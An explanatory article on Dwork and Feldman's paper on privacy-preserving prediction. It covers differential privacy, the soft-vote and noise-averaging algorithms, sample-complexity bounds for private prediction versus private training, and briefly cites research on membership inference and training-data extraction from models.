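# "Privacy-preserving Prediction" by Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman

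## What does it mean to keep a prediction private instead of a model?

*Privacy-preserving Prediction*, which Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman presented at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2018, studies machine learning on records about people, such as medical histories or purchases. A model can leak facts about the people in its training data. The standard solution is private training, which produces a model that reveals little about any one person even to someone who inspects every part of it. For some problems, this takes far more data than ordinary training. Dwork and Feldman pointed out that in many applications nobody outside the organisation sees the model. A credit bureau answers queries through an electronic interface, and a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis needs only the answer for one patient. They asked how much data it takes to make the answers private while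 the model stays hidden, and whether this is less than private training requires.

### The measure of privacy

Private training and private prediction both rely on differential privacy, a definition that Dwork and three co-authors introduced in 2006. It describes a randomised algorithm, not a dataset or a particular output. Take two datasets S and S′ of the same size that differ in a single record, and call them neighbours. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set O of possible outputs,

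Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness, so the guarantee holds without any assumption about where the data came from. It also holds in both directions, since either dataset can be S.

Suppose a hospital's service answers "high risk" or "low risk", with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Replacing one patient's record can then change the probability of either answer by a factor of at most e, about 2.72. If the service would answer "high risk" to some query with probability 20% when Ana's record is replaced by another patient's, the probability with Ana's record must lie between 7.4% and 54.4%. At ε = 0.1, the range shrinks to between 18.1% and 22.1%. The same bound limits what an observer can learn from an answer, though only loosely at ε = 1. Someone who starts with even odds on whether the data include Ana's record can be at most 73% sure after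 seeing one answer at ε = 1, and at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1.

If δ = 0, any answer that is impossible without Ana's record is also impossible with it. A positive δ allows answers that reveal her record was used, with total probability up to δ. The value of δ must be very small, because an algorithm that publishes one of the n records in full, chosen at random, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

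A deterministic algorithm cannot satisfy the definition (for any δ below 1) unless it ignores its data. If its answer depends on the data, then for some dataset, changing one record changes the answer, and the probability of the new answer goes from 0 to 1. A private algorithm that uses its data must therefore randomize its answers, and some of them will be wrong only because of that randomness.

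Post-processing is the property that matters most for comparing models with predictions. Anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is as private as the output itself. This is true because g(M(S)) lands in O exactly when M(S) lands in the set of outputs that g maps into O, and the privacy inequality already covers that set.

### Why a hidden model still leaks

A model can need privacy protection even if users can reach it only through an interface. The evidence begins with membership inference, the task of deciding whether a model's training data contained a given record. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that Ana's record was in the training data learns that she has the disease. Dwork and Feldman add that membership inference can help fill in the missing fields of a partial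 record.

Dwork and Feldman cite three results that were new at the time. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data, using only the prediction services that Google and Amazon then sold. On models of retail purchases trained on 10,000 records, their median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. Much of that leakage was associated with overfitting, meaning that the models did much better on their training data than on new data. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) found that unusual records can be exposed even without overfitting. They could identify certain cancer patients as members of the training data with 89% precision,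 though only in about 3% of the models they tried.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) planted one sentence containing a social security number in five megabytes of financial news. The model they trained on this text could complete the number, although the model was much too small to store the whole text. Common precautions against overfitting did not prevent this, but differentially private training did, while making the model somewhat less useful.

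Those systems are long out of date, but newer models still leak training data through their interfaces. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial language models in August and September 2025. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, yielded 10% or less. These results are strong evidence that restricting users to an interface does not prevent training data from leaking. They are weaker evidence about personal records such as patient files, which are not copied widely across the web as a famous novel is.

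A model's answers can also contain personal details. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures. It always returned a precise birthday, and it returned a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. Llama 3.2 is not hidden, since anyone can download it, but the measurement used only its answers. Public figures are again an easy case.

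The recent experiment closest to Dwork and Feldman's setting is probably in *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned six language models on datasets of their own, so they knew exactly which records were members, and then inferred membership from the models' answers alone. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.873, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o it was 0.950. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

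Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) reported contrary evidence about the same model in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. They looked at the data from OpenAI's original training runs and found that GPT-4o resisted membership inference better than older models did. The two findings are compatible if exposure depends on each record's share of the training data, and Chen and colleagues did find that their inferences worked better on smaller datasets. If so, a company that adapts a model to a few thousand customer records has more to worry about than the average author of a web page.

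Private training would be the direct solution, but Ha and colleagues think developers of mainstream language models are unlikely to adopt it in the foreseeable future because of the resources it requires and its effects on accuracy and model size. A weaker guarantee could therefore be useful if it requires fewer resources.

### The two definitions

Dwork and Feldman describe each training example as a pair (x, y), where x is an input, such as a patient's test results, and y is its label, such as a diagnosis. A prediction interface is an algorithm that holds a dataset S of n such pairs, receives a query x and returns a label. It may remember earlier queries and let them affect later answers.

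Dwork and Feldman's first definition covers the whole sequence of queries and answers. Let Q be any procedure for choosing queries, including one that bases each query on the answers so far. The prediction interface is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every Q, this sequence is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to the training set S. A single ε therefore applies to all the answers together, however an adversary chooses the queries.

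The second definition concerns one question. M is an (ε, δ)-differentially private prediction algorithm if, for every x, the single output M(S, x) is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to S. For yes-or-no labels, Dagan and Feldman (2020), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, write this as

Pr[M(S, x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′, x) = y] + δ

for all neighbours S and S′, every input x and both labels y. "Every input" includes the training points, so the bound holds even when the query is Ana's own record.

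Nearly all of the 2018 paper is about the second definition, which covers a single query. Dwork and Feldman say that how much harder it is to make one prediction privately is perhaps the most basic question in the area. An algorithm that answers one query can also be used to build one that answers many, with a privacy loss that grows with the number of queries, though they acknowledge that there may be better ways to handle long sequences. The single-query definition is also technically convenient. Once S is fixed, M(S, ·) is a rule that assigns a random label to each input, which is what a learning algorithm produces, so the standard theory of learning applies to it directly.

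If a trained model is differentially private, any number of answers computed from it are also private, by post-processing. But a private answer does not guarantee a private model. For example, an algorithm could look up each query x in the training data. If it finds x, it returns the recorded label with probability 73.1% and the opposite label with probability 26.9%. If it does not, it picks a label by tossing a fair coin. Whatever the data, each label has a probability between 26.9% and 73.1%, and the ratio of these bounds is e, so one answer is private with ε = 1 and δ = 0. But the model behind the answers is a table of probabilities, with 50% everywhere except at the training points, and anyone who reads it can recover every record exactly. Someone who queries the same training point a hundred times, with fresh randomness each time, can recover that record almost as surely.

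The guarantee therefore no longer holds if someone steals the model or the organisation publishes it. This matters in practice because a natural way to build private prediction is to keep ordinary, unprotected models behind the interface and add randomness only to their answers. The definition also doesn't protect the user's query. It compares S with S′ while x stays the same, so it limits what answers reveal about the training data but not what the operator learns from the query.

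Other gaps come from differential privacy itself and would remain under private training. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that learns a true correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone can then draw conclusions about a person with the trait, whether or not that person's record was in the data. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a related problem arises with text, because differential privacy limits how much one record changes the chance of an output, whereas extraction depends on how large that chance already is. A passage that a model would very likely produce even without a given record may still be extracted. Repetition makes this worse, because changing k records at once weakens the bound on the ratio of output probabilities from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 1 and ten copies of a text, the permitted factor is about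 22,000. A per-record guarantee would therefore have done little to prevent the extraction of a much-copied novel.

### How to count the cost

The comparison is based on sample complexity, the number n of training examples an algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy. Dwork and Feldman work mostly in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, in which examples are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The learner's error rate must be at most α above that of the best rule in a fixed class, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data.

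In the realizable setting, some rule in the class labels every example correctly, so the learner's error must be at most α. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such rule, so the learner's error can exceed that of the best rule in the class by at most α. For example, if the best cut-off on a blood test misclassifies 8% of patients and α is 1%, the learner may misclassify up to 9%.

The amount of data needed for ordinary learning depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold on a line returns 1 when x is at least some cut-off a and 0 otherwise. A single point can get either label, depending on the cut-off. But no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger, so thresholds have VC dimension 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms,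 ordinary learning takes about d/α examples in the realizable setting and d/α² in the agnostic one. For thresholds at α = 1%, that is on the order of 100 and 10,000 examples, respectively.

Dagan and Feldman note that differentially private training cannot learn thresholds on the whole real line from any finite number of examples, even though thresholds are one of the simplest classes. Private prediction is worth studying largely because it might avoid this limitation.

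The idea of making predictions private by combining several models is older than the definitions of private prediction. In 2014 Mikhail Bilenko, Dwork and four colleagues studied how to aggregate the predictions of models that were not themselves private. Because such models often nearly agree, they could answer many queries with a modest loss of privacy. Dwork and Feldman later used a form of aggregation, a randomised vote, as their baseline and worked out how much data it needs.

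## How much data does one private prediction need when a rule fits the labels?

In the realizable setting, models each trained on enough data agree on most inputs because they all come close to the same correct rule. Dwork and Feldman use a randomised vote that relies on this agreement. They also prove that no other algorithm can succeed with much less data in the worst case.

### The soft vote

The algorithm splits the n training examples at random into r equal parts and trains an ordinary, non-private model on each. Given a query x, it runs every model on x. Let v be the number of votes for 1 minus the number of votes for 0. The algorithm then outputs 1 with probability

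e^(εv/2) / (1 + e^(εv/2))

and 0 otherwise. A tie gives each label a probability of one half, and a large majority makes the output nearly certain. An ordinary majority vote would not be private, since it is deterministic.

The privacy proof is short. Replacing one person's record changes one part of the data and therefore at most one model. If that model switches its vote, v moves by 2. Write a for the value of εv/2 with Ana's record in the data and b for its value with another patient's record in her place, so that a and b differ by at most ε. The ratio of the two probabilities of output 1 is

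e^(a−b) · (1 + e^b) / (1 + e^a).

If a is larger than b, the fraction on the right is below 1, so the ratio is below e^(a−b), which is at most e^ε. If a is smaller, the ratio is below 1 because the probability of output 1 rises with v. The same argument applies to output 0 with the sign of v reversed. One answer is therefore ε-differentially private with δ = 0. The proof does not depend on the quality of the models or the origin of the data, so privacy holds even when bad labels make the vote inaccurate.

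With ε = 1 and an allowed error of α = 0.1, the algorithm uses 23 models. Suppose 20 of them vote for 1. Then v is 17, and the probability of output 0 is about 0.020%. If one of the 20 switches, v falls to 15 and the probability rises to about 0.055%. This is an increase by a factor of 2.717, just under e, but only about 0.035 percentage points. When the vote is 12 to 11, the algorithm outputs the majority label only 62% of the time.

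The soft vote is a case of the exponential mechanism, a general method for making private choices that McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, give a clear statement of it. The method starts from a fixed, finite list of candidates. Each has a score that depends on the data and changes by at most Δ when one record changes. The method picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(ε·score/(2Δ)). Here the candidates are the labels 0 and 1, the score is the number of votes, and Δ is 1. The odds of 1 against 0 are then e^(εv/2), exactly as above. The 2 in the exponent is necessary because one record can raise one label's score while lowering the other's. (Dwork and Feldman's informal description omits it, but their theorem has it. Without it, the vote would guarantee only 2ε.)

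### From votes to examples

The number of models comes from the accuracy proof. Each model has to reach an error of at most α/4, and may fail to do so with probability at most β/r, so all r models succeed together with probability at least 1 − β. On a random input, the average number of wrong votes is then at most αr/4. It follows, by Markov's inequality, that a third or more of the votes can be wrong on at most 3α/4 of inputs. Everywhere else the correct label leads by at least r/3 votes, and the soft vote picks the wrong one with probability at most e^(−εr/6). This is no more than α/4 if

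r = ⌈6 ln(4/α)/ε⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The two sources of error then add up to at most α.

At α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 22.1, which rounds up to 23 models. Stronger privacy, at ε = 0.1, raises the number to 222. Greater accuracy, at α = 0.01 with ε still at 1, raises it only to 36, but each model needs more data.

Ordinary learning takes on the order of (d ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))/α examples. Multiplying by r gives about d/(εα) examples for the soft vote, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 1, private prediction therefore needs only a logarithmic factor more examples than ordinary learning, but the constant factor is large. In the example, each of the 23 models must have a quarter of the error allowed in the final answer, which takes roughly four times the data, so the proof requires roughly 90 times the data of ordinary training to 10% error. A practical system might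 need less, because the proof allows for the worst case at each step.

*Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) uses the soft vote, with the same formula for r, as part of an algorithm for noisy labels.

### Why much less data cannot suffice

Dwork and Feldman prove that every private prediction algorithm for a class of VC dimension d needs at least d/(32εα) examples for some data distribution. This holds even if δ is as large as ε/3.

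Their proof relies on group privacy, which extends the guarantee from one changed record to k. One can get from S to a dataset S′ that differs in k records by changing one record at a time. Each step costs another factor of e^ε and another δ, and together they give

Pr[M(S, x) = y] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(S′, x) = y] + k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.

When k is well below 1/ε, e^(kε) is close to 1, so changing all k records hardly changes the probability of any answer. An algorithm therefore cannot reliably predict a point's label from only a few records of that point.

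To turn this into a bound on n, take d points that the class can label in every possible way, and choose each point's true label by tossing a fair coin. Some rule in the class fits the labels however the coins land, and the labels of the other points carry no information about a given point's label. Draw the training examples uniformly from these points. Let the allowed error be 1/4 and the allowed failure probability 1/12. The chance of a wrong answer, averaged over the points, is then at most 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, so for some point i the chance p of a wrong answer is at most 1/3.

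Now suppose that n is at most d/(8ε). Point i appears 1/(8ε) times on average or less, and for small ε it appears at most 1/(4ε) times with probability at least 23/24. Flip the label on every copy of i. By group privacy, the probability of any given answer at i before the flip is at most 3/2 times its probability afterwards, plus 1/6. (Of that 1/6, δ contributes 1/8 and the samples with too many copies contribute 1/24.) Because the coin was fair, the flipped data are just as likely as the original data, and for them the old label is the wrong answer. The algorithm therefore gives the old label after the flip with probability p. Before the flip the old label was correct, and the algorithm gave it with probability 1 − p. Hence

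1 − p < (3/2)·p + 1/6,

which means that p is greater than 1/3, a contradiction. So n must exceed d/(8ε). For larger ε, the data that ordinary learning needs anyway give a bound of the same order.

The extension to smaller α puts probability 1 − 4α on one point with a known label and divides the remaining 4α among the other points. Only about a 4α fraction of the examples is then useful, which raises the requirement to d/(32εα).

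The upper and lower bounds differ only by constants and logarithmic factors, and *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) describes the number of examples needed for a single query as proportional to the VC dimension. The lower bound holds even when δ is as large as ε/3, which is usually far larger than 1/n, the level at which the definition already stops protecting whole records. Allowing such a large δ therefore reduces the number of examples needed by no more than logarithmic factors. In private training, by contrast, allowing even a tiny δ can change that number drastically.

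### What private training costs under pure privacy

Differential privacy is called pure when δ = 0 and approximate when δ is small and positive. The exponential mechanism can also train a whole model with pure privacy, by choosing among the rules in the class C and scoring each rule by the number of training examples it labels correctly. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed in 2008 that about log|C|/(εα) examples are enough, where |C| is the number of rules. The logarithm appears because each additional rule is another chance to pick a bad one. In *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners*, Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014) showed that the probability of picking a rule that mislabels more than a fraction γ of the n training examples is at most |C|·e^(−εγn/2). The soft vote chooses between only two candidates, regardless of the size of C.

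The number of rules in a class can overstate how many examples private training needs. Consider the rules that return 1 at exactly one of N values and 0 elsewhere. There are N of them, but a constant number of examples is enough for private training, because a much shorter list of rules can replace the full class. The learner draws this list at random, without looking at the data, and then uses the exponential mechanism to choose a rule from it. This works if, for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs, the list is likely to contain a good approximation. The representation dimension R is the logarithm of the length of the shortest lists that suffice. Beimel and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed by the best method of pure private training is proportional to R when ε and α are fixed.

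Feldman and Xiao (2014), in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity*, found another way to calculate R. Suppose Alice knows a rule and Bob knows an input x. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then work out the label of x with probability at least 2/3. If they share a source of random numbers, the number of bits she needs is R, up to a constant factor. For thresholds on N values, Bob has to decide which of two numbers is larger, which requires a message of order log N bits. R is therefore of order log N, although the VC dimension of thresholds is only 1. This suggests that prediction is easier than training because a prediction algorithm sees the query before it answers, while a training algorithm, like Alice, must prepare for every possible x.

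R can exceed the VC dimension d by a factor of about the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. For linear classifiers on a grid with p dimensions and N values per dimension, Dwork and Feldman put R at about p² log N and d at about p.

An advantage in growth is not always an advantage in practice. Take thresholds on 32-bit whole numbers, with ε = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. Standard probability bounds guarantee that pure private training succeeds with about 2,100 examples. The soft vote's guarantee takes about 5,700, or 246 for each of 23 models. Only with much finer inputs does the order reverse: at 128 bits, private training needs about 7,400 examples and the soft vote still 5,700. (Dwork and Feldman's separate algorithm for thresholds has a smaller overhead than the soft vote.)

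### Approximate privacy and the results of 2026

Allowing a small positive δ greatly reduces the data needed to train thresholds privately. The amount needed then grows with log* N, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or less. This number is only 4 at N = 65,536 and does not exceed 5 until N passes 2^65,536.

In 2018 Dwork and Feldman could cite a log* N lower bound only for learners that must output a threshold. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) removed that restriction the same year, and *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave a nearly matching algorithm. Because of this lower bound, private training fails for thresholds on the whole real line, where the soft vote still works just as well. The proof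 helps explain the difference. On a suitable set of inputs, the model's probability of answering 1 jumps slightly at one of the training points, and an observer can find that point by binary search. The search requires knowing the model's behaviour at many inputs, which a single answer does not reveal.

For other classes, the number of examples that private training needs depends partly on the Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time. Approximate private training is possible exactly when L is finite. L is never smaller than d and can be much larger, so researchers wanted to know how strongly the number of examples depends on it. *An Õptimal Differentially Private PAC Learner for Concept Classes* (2025) settled the case of VC dimension 1, where the number follows log* L. It was natural to conjecture that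 some polynomial in d and log* L would suffice for every class. If so, private training would rarely need many more examples than private prediction. At the COLT conference in summer 2026, Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia asked more broadly, in *Invited Open Problem*, whether privacy makes learning much harder.

In October 2026 Moran and Yan proved that about L log L examples always suffice. The best earlier bound grew as the fifth power of L. The same month, *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) constructed classes with equal d and equal L that need different numbers of examples, so no formula in d and L alone can be exact. In November, *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2026) disproved the conjecture by constructing classes with VC dimension 2 for which private training needs on the order of L log L examples, for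 arbitrarily large L.

Stemmer and Tsfadia's construction uses a hidden chain of L − 2 nested sets, and each example identifies one set in the chain. Without privacy, one example is enough to name a member of the largest set, since it contains every member of the smaller sets. A private algorithm needs on the order of log L examples per level, because if the examples from one level are missing, many sets could equally well fill the gap. They designed the class so that any accurate model reveals a member of the largest set, which makes learning at least as hard as naming one. For the same classes, the amount of data needed for one private prediction does not depend on L.

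This is the strongest evidence so far that hiding the model can save data under approximate privacy, but the classes involved are enormous. The largest gap that Stemmer and Tsfadia prove at VC dimension 2 grows as log log log|C|, where |C| is the number of rules in the class, and it reaches 10 only when the class has 2^(2^1024) rules. Nissim and colleagues point out that any realistic class is finite, and that log|C| examples are then enough. It is not known whether private training ever needs nearly that many when d is small. Researchers are also still looking for a quantity that determines how many examples private training needs, as the VC dimension does for ordinary learning. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, used an AI system to look for one, and it obtained nearly matching bounds for classes that are products of independent parts, each with VC dimension 1.

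## What changes when labels are noisy or predictions are numbers?

In the agnostic setting there may be no rule that fits all the labels, so models trained on different parts of the data can disagree on many inputs. A majority vote can then have a higher error rate than the individual models. For example, suppose three separate groups of inputs each make up 5% of the total, and each of three models is wrong on a different two groups and right everywhere else. Each model has an error rate of 10%, but the majority vote is wrong on 15% of inputs, because two models are wrong on each group. The soft vote has the same problem, because when many models split two to one, it almost always outputs the majority label. Using the answer of one model picked at random would give an error rate of only 10%.

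### Averaging with Laplace noise

For noisy labels, Dwork and Feldman train r ordinary models on separate parts of the data. Let v(x) be the fraction of them that predict 1 on the query x. Outputting 1 with probability v(x) is the same as using the prediction of a randomly chosen model, so the error rate equals the models' average. But this is not private for any ε when δ = 0. If every model predicts 0, the output is never 1, while changing one record could change one model's prediction and raise the probability of 1 from zero to 1/r.

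The algorithm fixes this by adding random noise to v(x) before using it as a probability. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The scale b is the average absolute value of the noise. Changing one record shifts v(x) by at most 1/r, which changes the density of the noisy value at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/(rb)). Setting b = 1/(rε) makes this bound e^ε. The algorithm then replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, and outputs 1 with the resulting probability. By the post-processing property, these last steps do not weaken the privacy guarantee.

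The noise raises the probability of a wrong answer by at most the size of the noise, which averages 1/(rε). Keeping this increase below α takes about 1/(εα) models. In the agnostic setting each model needs about d/α² examples, so the total is about d/(εα³). To leave room for the models' own errors, Dwork and Feldman double the number of models to 2/(εα). At ε = 1, that is 20 models for α = 0.1 and 200 for α = 0.01. The soft vote uses 36 models for α = 0.01.

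Averaging uses many more examples than the known lower bound of about d/(εα) + d/α², which combines the lower bound from the realizable setting with the number of examples that ordinary agnostic learning needs. Pure private training takes about R/(εα) + d/α² examples, where R is the representation dimension, and it makes every prediction private. Averaging therefore needs fewer examples than private training only if R exceeds roughly d/α², which is 10,000 times d at α = 1%. For many finite classes, the best method known in 2018 for making one prediction private with noisy labels was to train the whole model privately.

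### When the prediction is a number

Averaging works because it limits how far one record can move a prediction. Dwork and Feldman call this property uniform prediction stability. A learning algorithm A has it with rate γ if

|A(S, x) − A(S′, x)| ≤ γ

for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every input x. Adding Laplace noise of scale γ/ε then makes one prediction ε-differentially private. (The proof of their Lemma 4.5 misprints the scale as ε/γ, which would add more noise to more stable predictions.) For a model that answers 0 or 1, γ can be as large as 1, which is no restriction at all. Averaging r models divides γ by r.

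Some algorithms are stable enough without averaging. In convex regression, the prediction is a number that depends on a vector w of p parameters. The loss measures how bad the prediction is and is a convex function of w, as in linear regression with absolute errors. Assume that w has length at most 1, that moving w changes a prediction by at most the distance moved, and that the loss changes by at most as much as the prediction does.

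Ordinary training picks the w with the smallest average loss on the data. If the average loss is nearly flat around its minimum, changing one record can move the minimum a long way. Regularisation prevents this by adding λ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so that the sum curves upwards in every direction. A single record contributes only 1/n of the average loss, so it can move the best w, and therefore any prediction, by at most 4/(λn).

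A larger λ makes predictions more stable, but it also pulls w towards zero, which can add up to λ to the loss. The excess loss is on average at most

λ + (4/(λn)) · (1 + 1/ε),

where 4/(λn) covers the difference between old and new data and 4/(λnε) covers the noise. The best choice of λ makes this 4√((1 + 1/ε)/n). For ε = 1 and α = 0.1, 3,200 examples are enough. In that case λ is 0.05, one record can move a prediction by at most 0.025, and the noise also has an average size of 0.025. For ε up to 1, the number of examples grows as 1/(εα²), whatever the number of parameters.

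Privacy increases the average loss even less if the loss function is smooth, meaning that its slope changes gradually, as with squared error. The effects of positive and negative noise on the average loss then nearly cancel, and the increase due to noise falls from about γ/ε to about γ²/ε². With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.1, the noise adds at most 0.01 to a bound that is 0.02 without it (taking the constant for smoothness to be 1).

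The bounds that Dwork and Feldman cite for private training depend on p, the number of model parameters. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they are p/(εα²) under pure privacy and √p/(εα²) under approximate privacy. For a model with a million parameters, these bounds are a million and a thousand times the one for private prediction, respectively.

That contrast soon weakened. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) showed that private training can reach an excess loss of order 1/√n, the same as ordinary training, in the range of parameters most common in practice. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives algorithms that achieve the optimal loss in time proportional to n, and notes that the loss provably increases once p reaches n. In convex regression, private prediction therefore has its clearest remaining advantage for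 models with at least as many parameters as training examples.

### A walk along the line

For thresholds, Dwork and Feldman found an algorithm that does not aggregate models at all. Given a query x, it does the following:

1. Sort the training examples by their position on the line.
2. Start at v = 0 and go through the examples up to and including x, from left to right.
3. Add 1 to v for each label 1, and subtract 1 for each label 0.
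4. After each step, if v has gone above T or below −T, move it back to that limit.
5. Output 1 with probability e^(εv/2)/(1 + e^(εv/2)), the formula of the soft vote.

Here is the walk for ten examples with T = 2 and ε = 1. The fourth and fifth labels are out of order, so no threshold fits all ten labels.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
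| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position v | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of output 1 | 38% | 27% | 27% | 38% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 73% |

The limit takes effect at the third and tenth examples. Without it, a thousand zeros would take the walk to −1,000, and it would take a thousand ones to get back to the middle. A limit of 2 also keeps the algorithm's confidence from exceeding 73%, so in practice T has to be larger.

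The privacy proof compares the walks for two datasets that differ in one record. Removing an example shifts v by at most 1 at that point. Both walks then take the same steps, which never move them further apart, although the limit can bring them closer together. Replacing a record means removing one example and inserting another, so v changes by at most 2, as in the soft vote. In the table, changing the seventh label to 0 puts the walk at −2 instead of 0. The probability of output 1 at that point falls from 50% to 27%, a factor of 1.86, which is below e. By the tenth example, the two walks are only 1 apart.

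The walk's accuracy follows from counting errors at the steps between neighbouring positions, such as 0 and 1. The walk cannot go up from 0 to 1 twice without coming down in between, so the labels at these steps alternate. For each pair of opposite labels, the algorithm makes at most one error in expectation. A threshold does no better on most pairs, since it gives both points the same label unless its cut-off lies between them. Including the exceptions, the algorithm makes at most 3/2 more expected errors than the best threshold for each of the 2T gaps between positions, or 3T in all. When the limit stops a step, the label agrees with the side the walk is on, and the algorithm is wrong there with probability at most e^(−εT/2). Its error rate on the training data is therefore at most 3T/n + e^(−εT/2) above that of the best threshold.

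For α = 0.1 and ε = 1, Dwork and Feldman's formulas give T = 6 and n = 360, which makes each of the two terms about 0.05. The formulas don't depend on the number of possible inputs, so 360 examples are enough even on the whole real line, where private training is impossible. The method also works for rules that switch between 0 and 1 several times, but with ten switches it needs four times as many examples.

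### From training data to new data

The figure of 0.1 applies only to the training data. On new data, Dwork and Feldman prove that the average error is at most

e^ε · (error of the best threshold + α).

At ε = 1, this bound is 27% if some threshold is perfect. If the best threshold misclassifies 20% of inputs, the bound is 82%, which is worse than the 50% error of random guessing. The algorithm therefore needs a small ε when labels are noisy, even if the application's privacy requirement allows a larger one. Setting both ε and α to 0.05 keeps the average error within 10 percentage points of the best threshold's, but requires about 17,700 examples. When some threshold is perfect, about 1,300 examples give an average error of 10% at ε = 1. The soft vote needed 5,700, but its guarantee holds with 95% probability, not only on average.

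Dwork and Feldman use privacy to show that the model works on new data. The usual method, bounding the complexity of the rules the model could have learned, fails here because the walk can produce very complicated rules. If a new example z replaces one of the training examples, prediction privacy guarantees that the probability of an error at z before the swap is at most e^ε times the probability afterwards. After the swap, z is a training example like any other, so the probability of an error there is, on average, the training error. This argument requires the privacy definition to cover every query, including the training points.

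The factor e^ε allows real overfitting. The earlier algorithm looks up each query in its training data and tosses a coin if the query isn't there. At ε = 1 it is wrong on 27% of training points and 50% of new ones, again a ratio of 1.86.

Full differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee than private prediction about how far the error can stray from its average. To bound the average of the k-th power of the error on new data, the proof swaps in k new examples at once. If the model itself is private, all k predictions come from one private output, so group privacy gives a factor of e^(kε). If only single predictions are private, each of the k predictions contributes a factor of e^(kε), for a total of e^(k²ε). For k = 3 and ε = 0.1, the factors are 1.35 and 2.46.

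Because of this weakness, Dwork and Feldman could show that the walk succeeds with high probability only in the realizable setting and for small ε. They left the agnostic case open, and Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, settled it. Private predictions are stable in the additive sense, with γ = e^ε − 1. Feldman and Vondrák proved that with probability 1 − β, the error of any γ-stable algorithm on new data differs from its training error by at most a constant times

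γ log(n) log(n/β) + √(log(1/β)/n).

The classical bound had a term of order γ√n, which their *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) had reduced to √γ. With the new bound, the walk's sample complexity is optimal up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. But the bound is informative only for large datasets. For n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, its first term is already above 1.

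### Closing the gap for noisy labels

The walk matched the lower bound of d/(εα) + d/α² for thresholds, but for general classes the best upper bound was still d/(εα³) or the sample complexity of private training. Dagan and Feldman improved that upper bound in 2020 with two algorithms.

One algorithm starts from a learner that is stable but not yet private. The learner draws a random subset T containing a fraction γ/2 of the examples, and lists one rule from the class for each way the class can label T. It then uses the exponential mechanism to choose a rule from the list, scoring each by its errors on the whole dataset, and answers the query with that rule. Changing one record can alter the list only if the record is in T, which has probability at most γ/2. Otherwise the change affects only the scores, and moves the probability of any answer by at most γ/2. The learner is therefore γ-stable,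 and about d/(γα) + d/α² examples are enough.

To make the stable learner private, Dagan and Feldman set γ = εα/2 and flip the final answer with probability α. If α = 0.1 and ε = 1, one record might change the probability of answering 1 from 0 to 5%. The ratio between these probabilities is infinite, but flipping changes them to 10% and 14%, a ratio of 1.4. In general, flipping gives each label a probability of at least α, so a change of εα/2 is at most a factor of 1 + ε/2, which is below e^ε. The flips add at most α to the error, and the method needs about d/(εα²) examples in total. The stable learner accounts for the reduction in examples, since the averaging method would still need about 1/(εα) models even if its answer were flipped in the same way.

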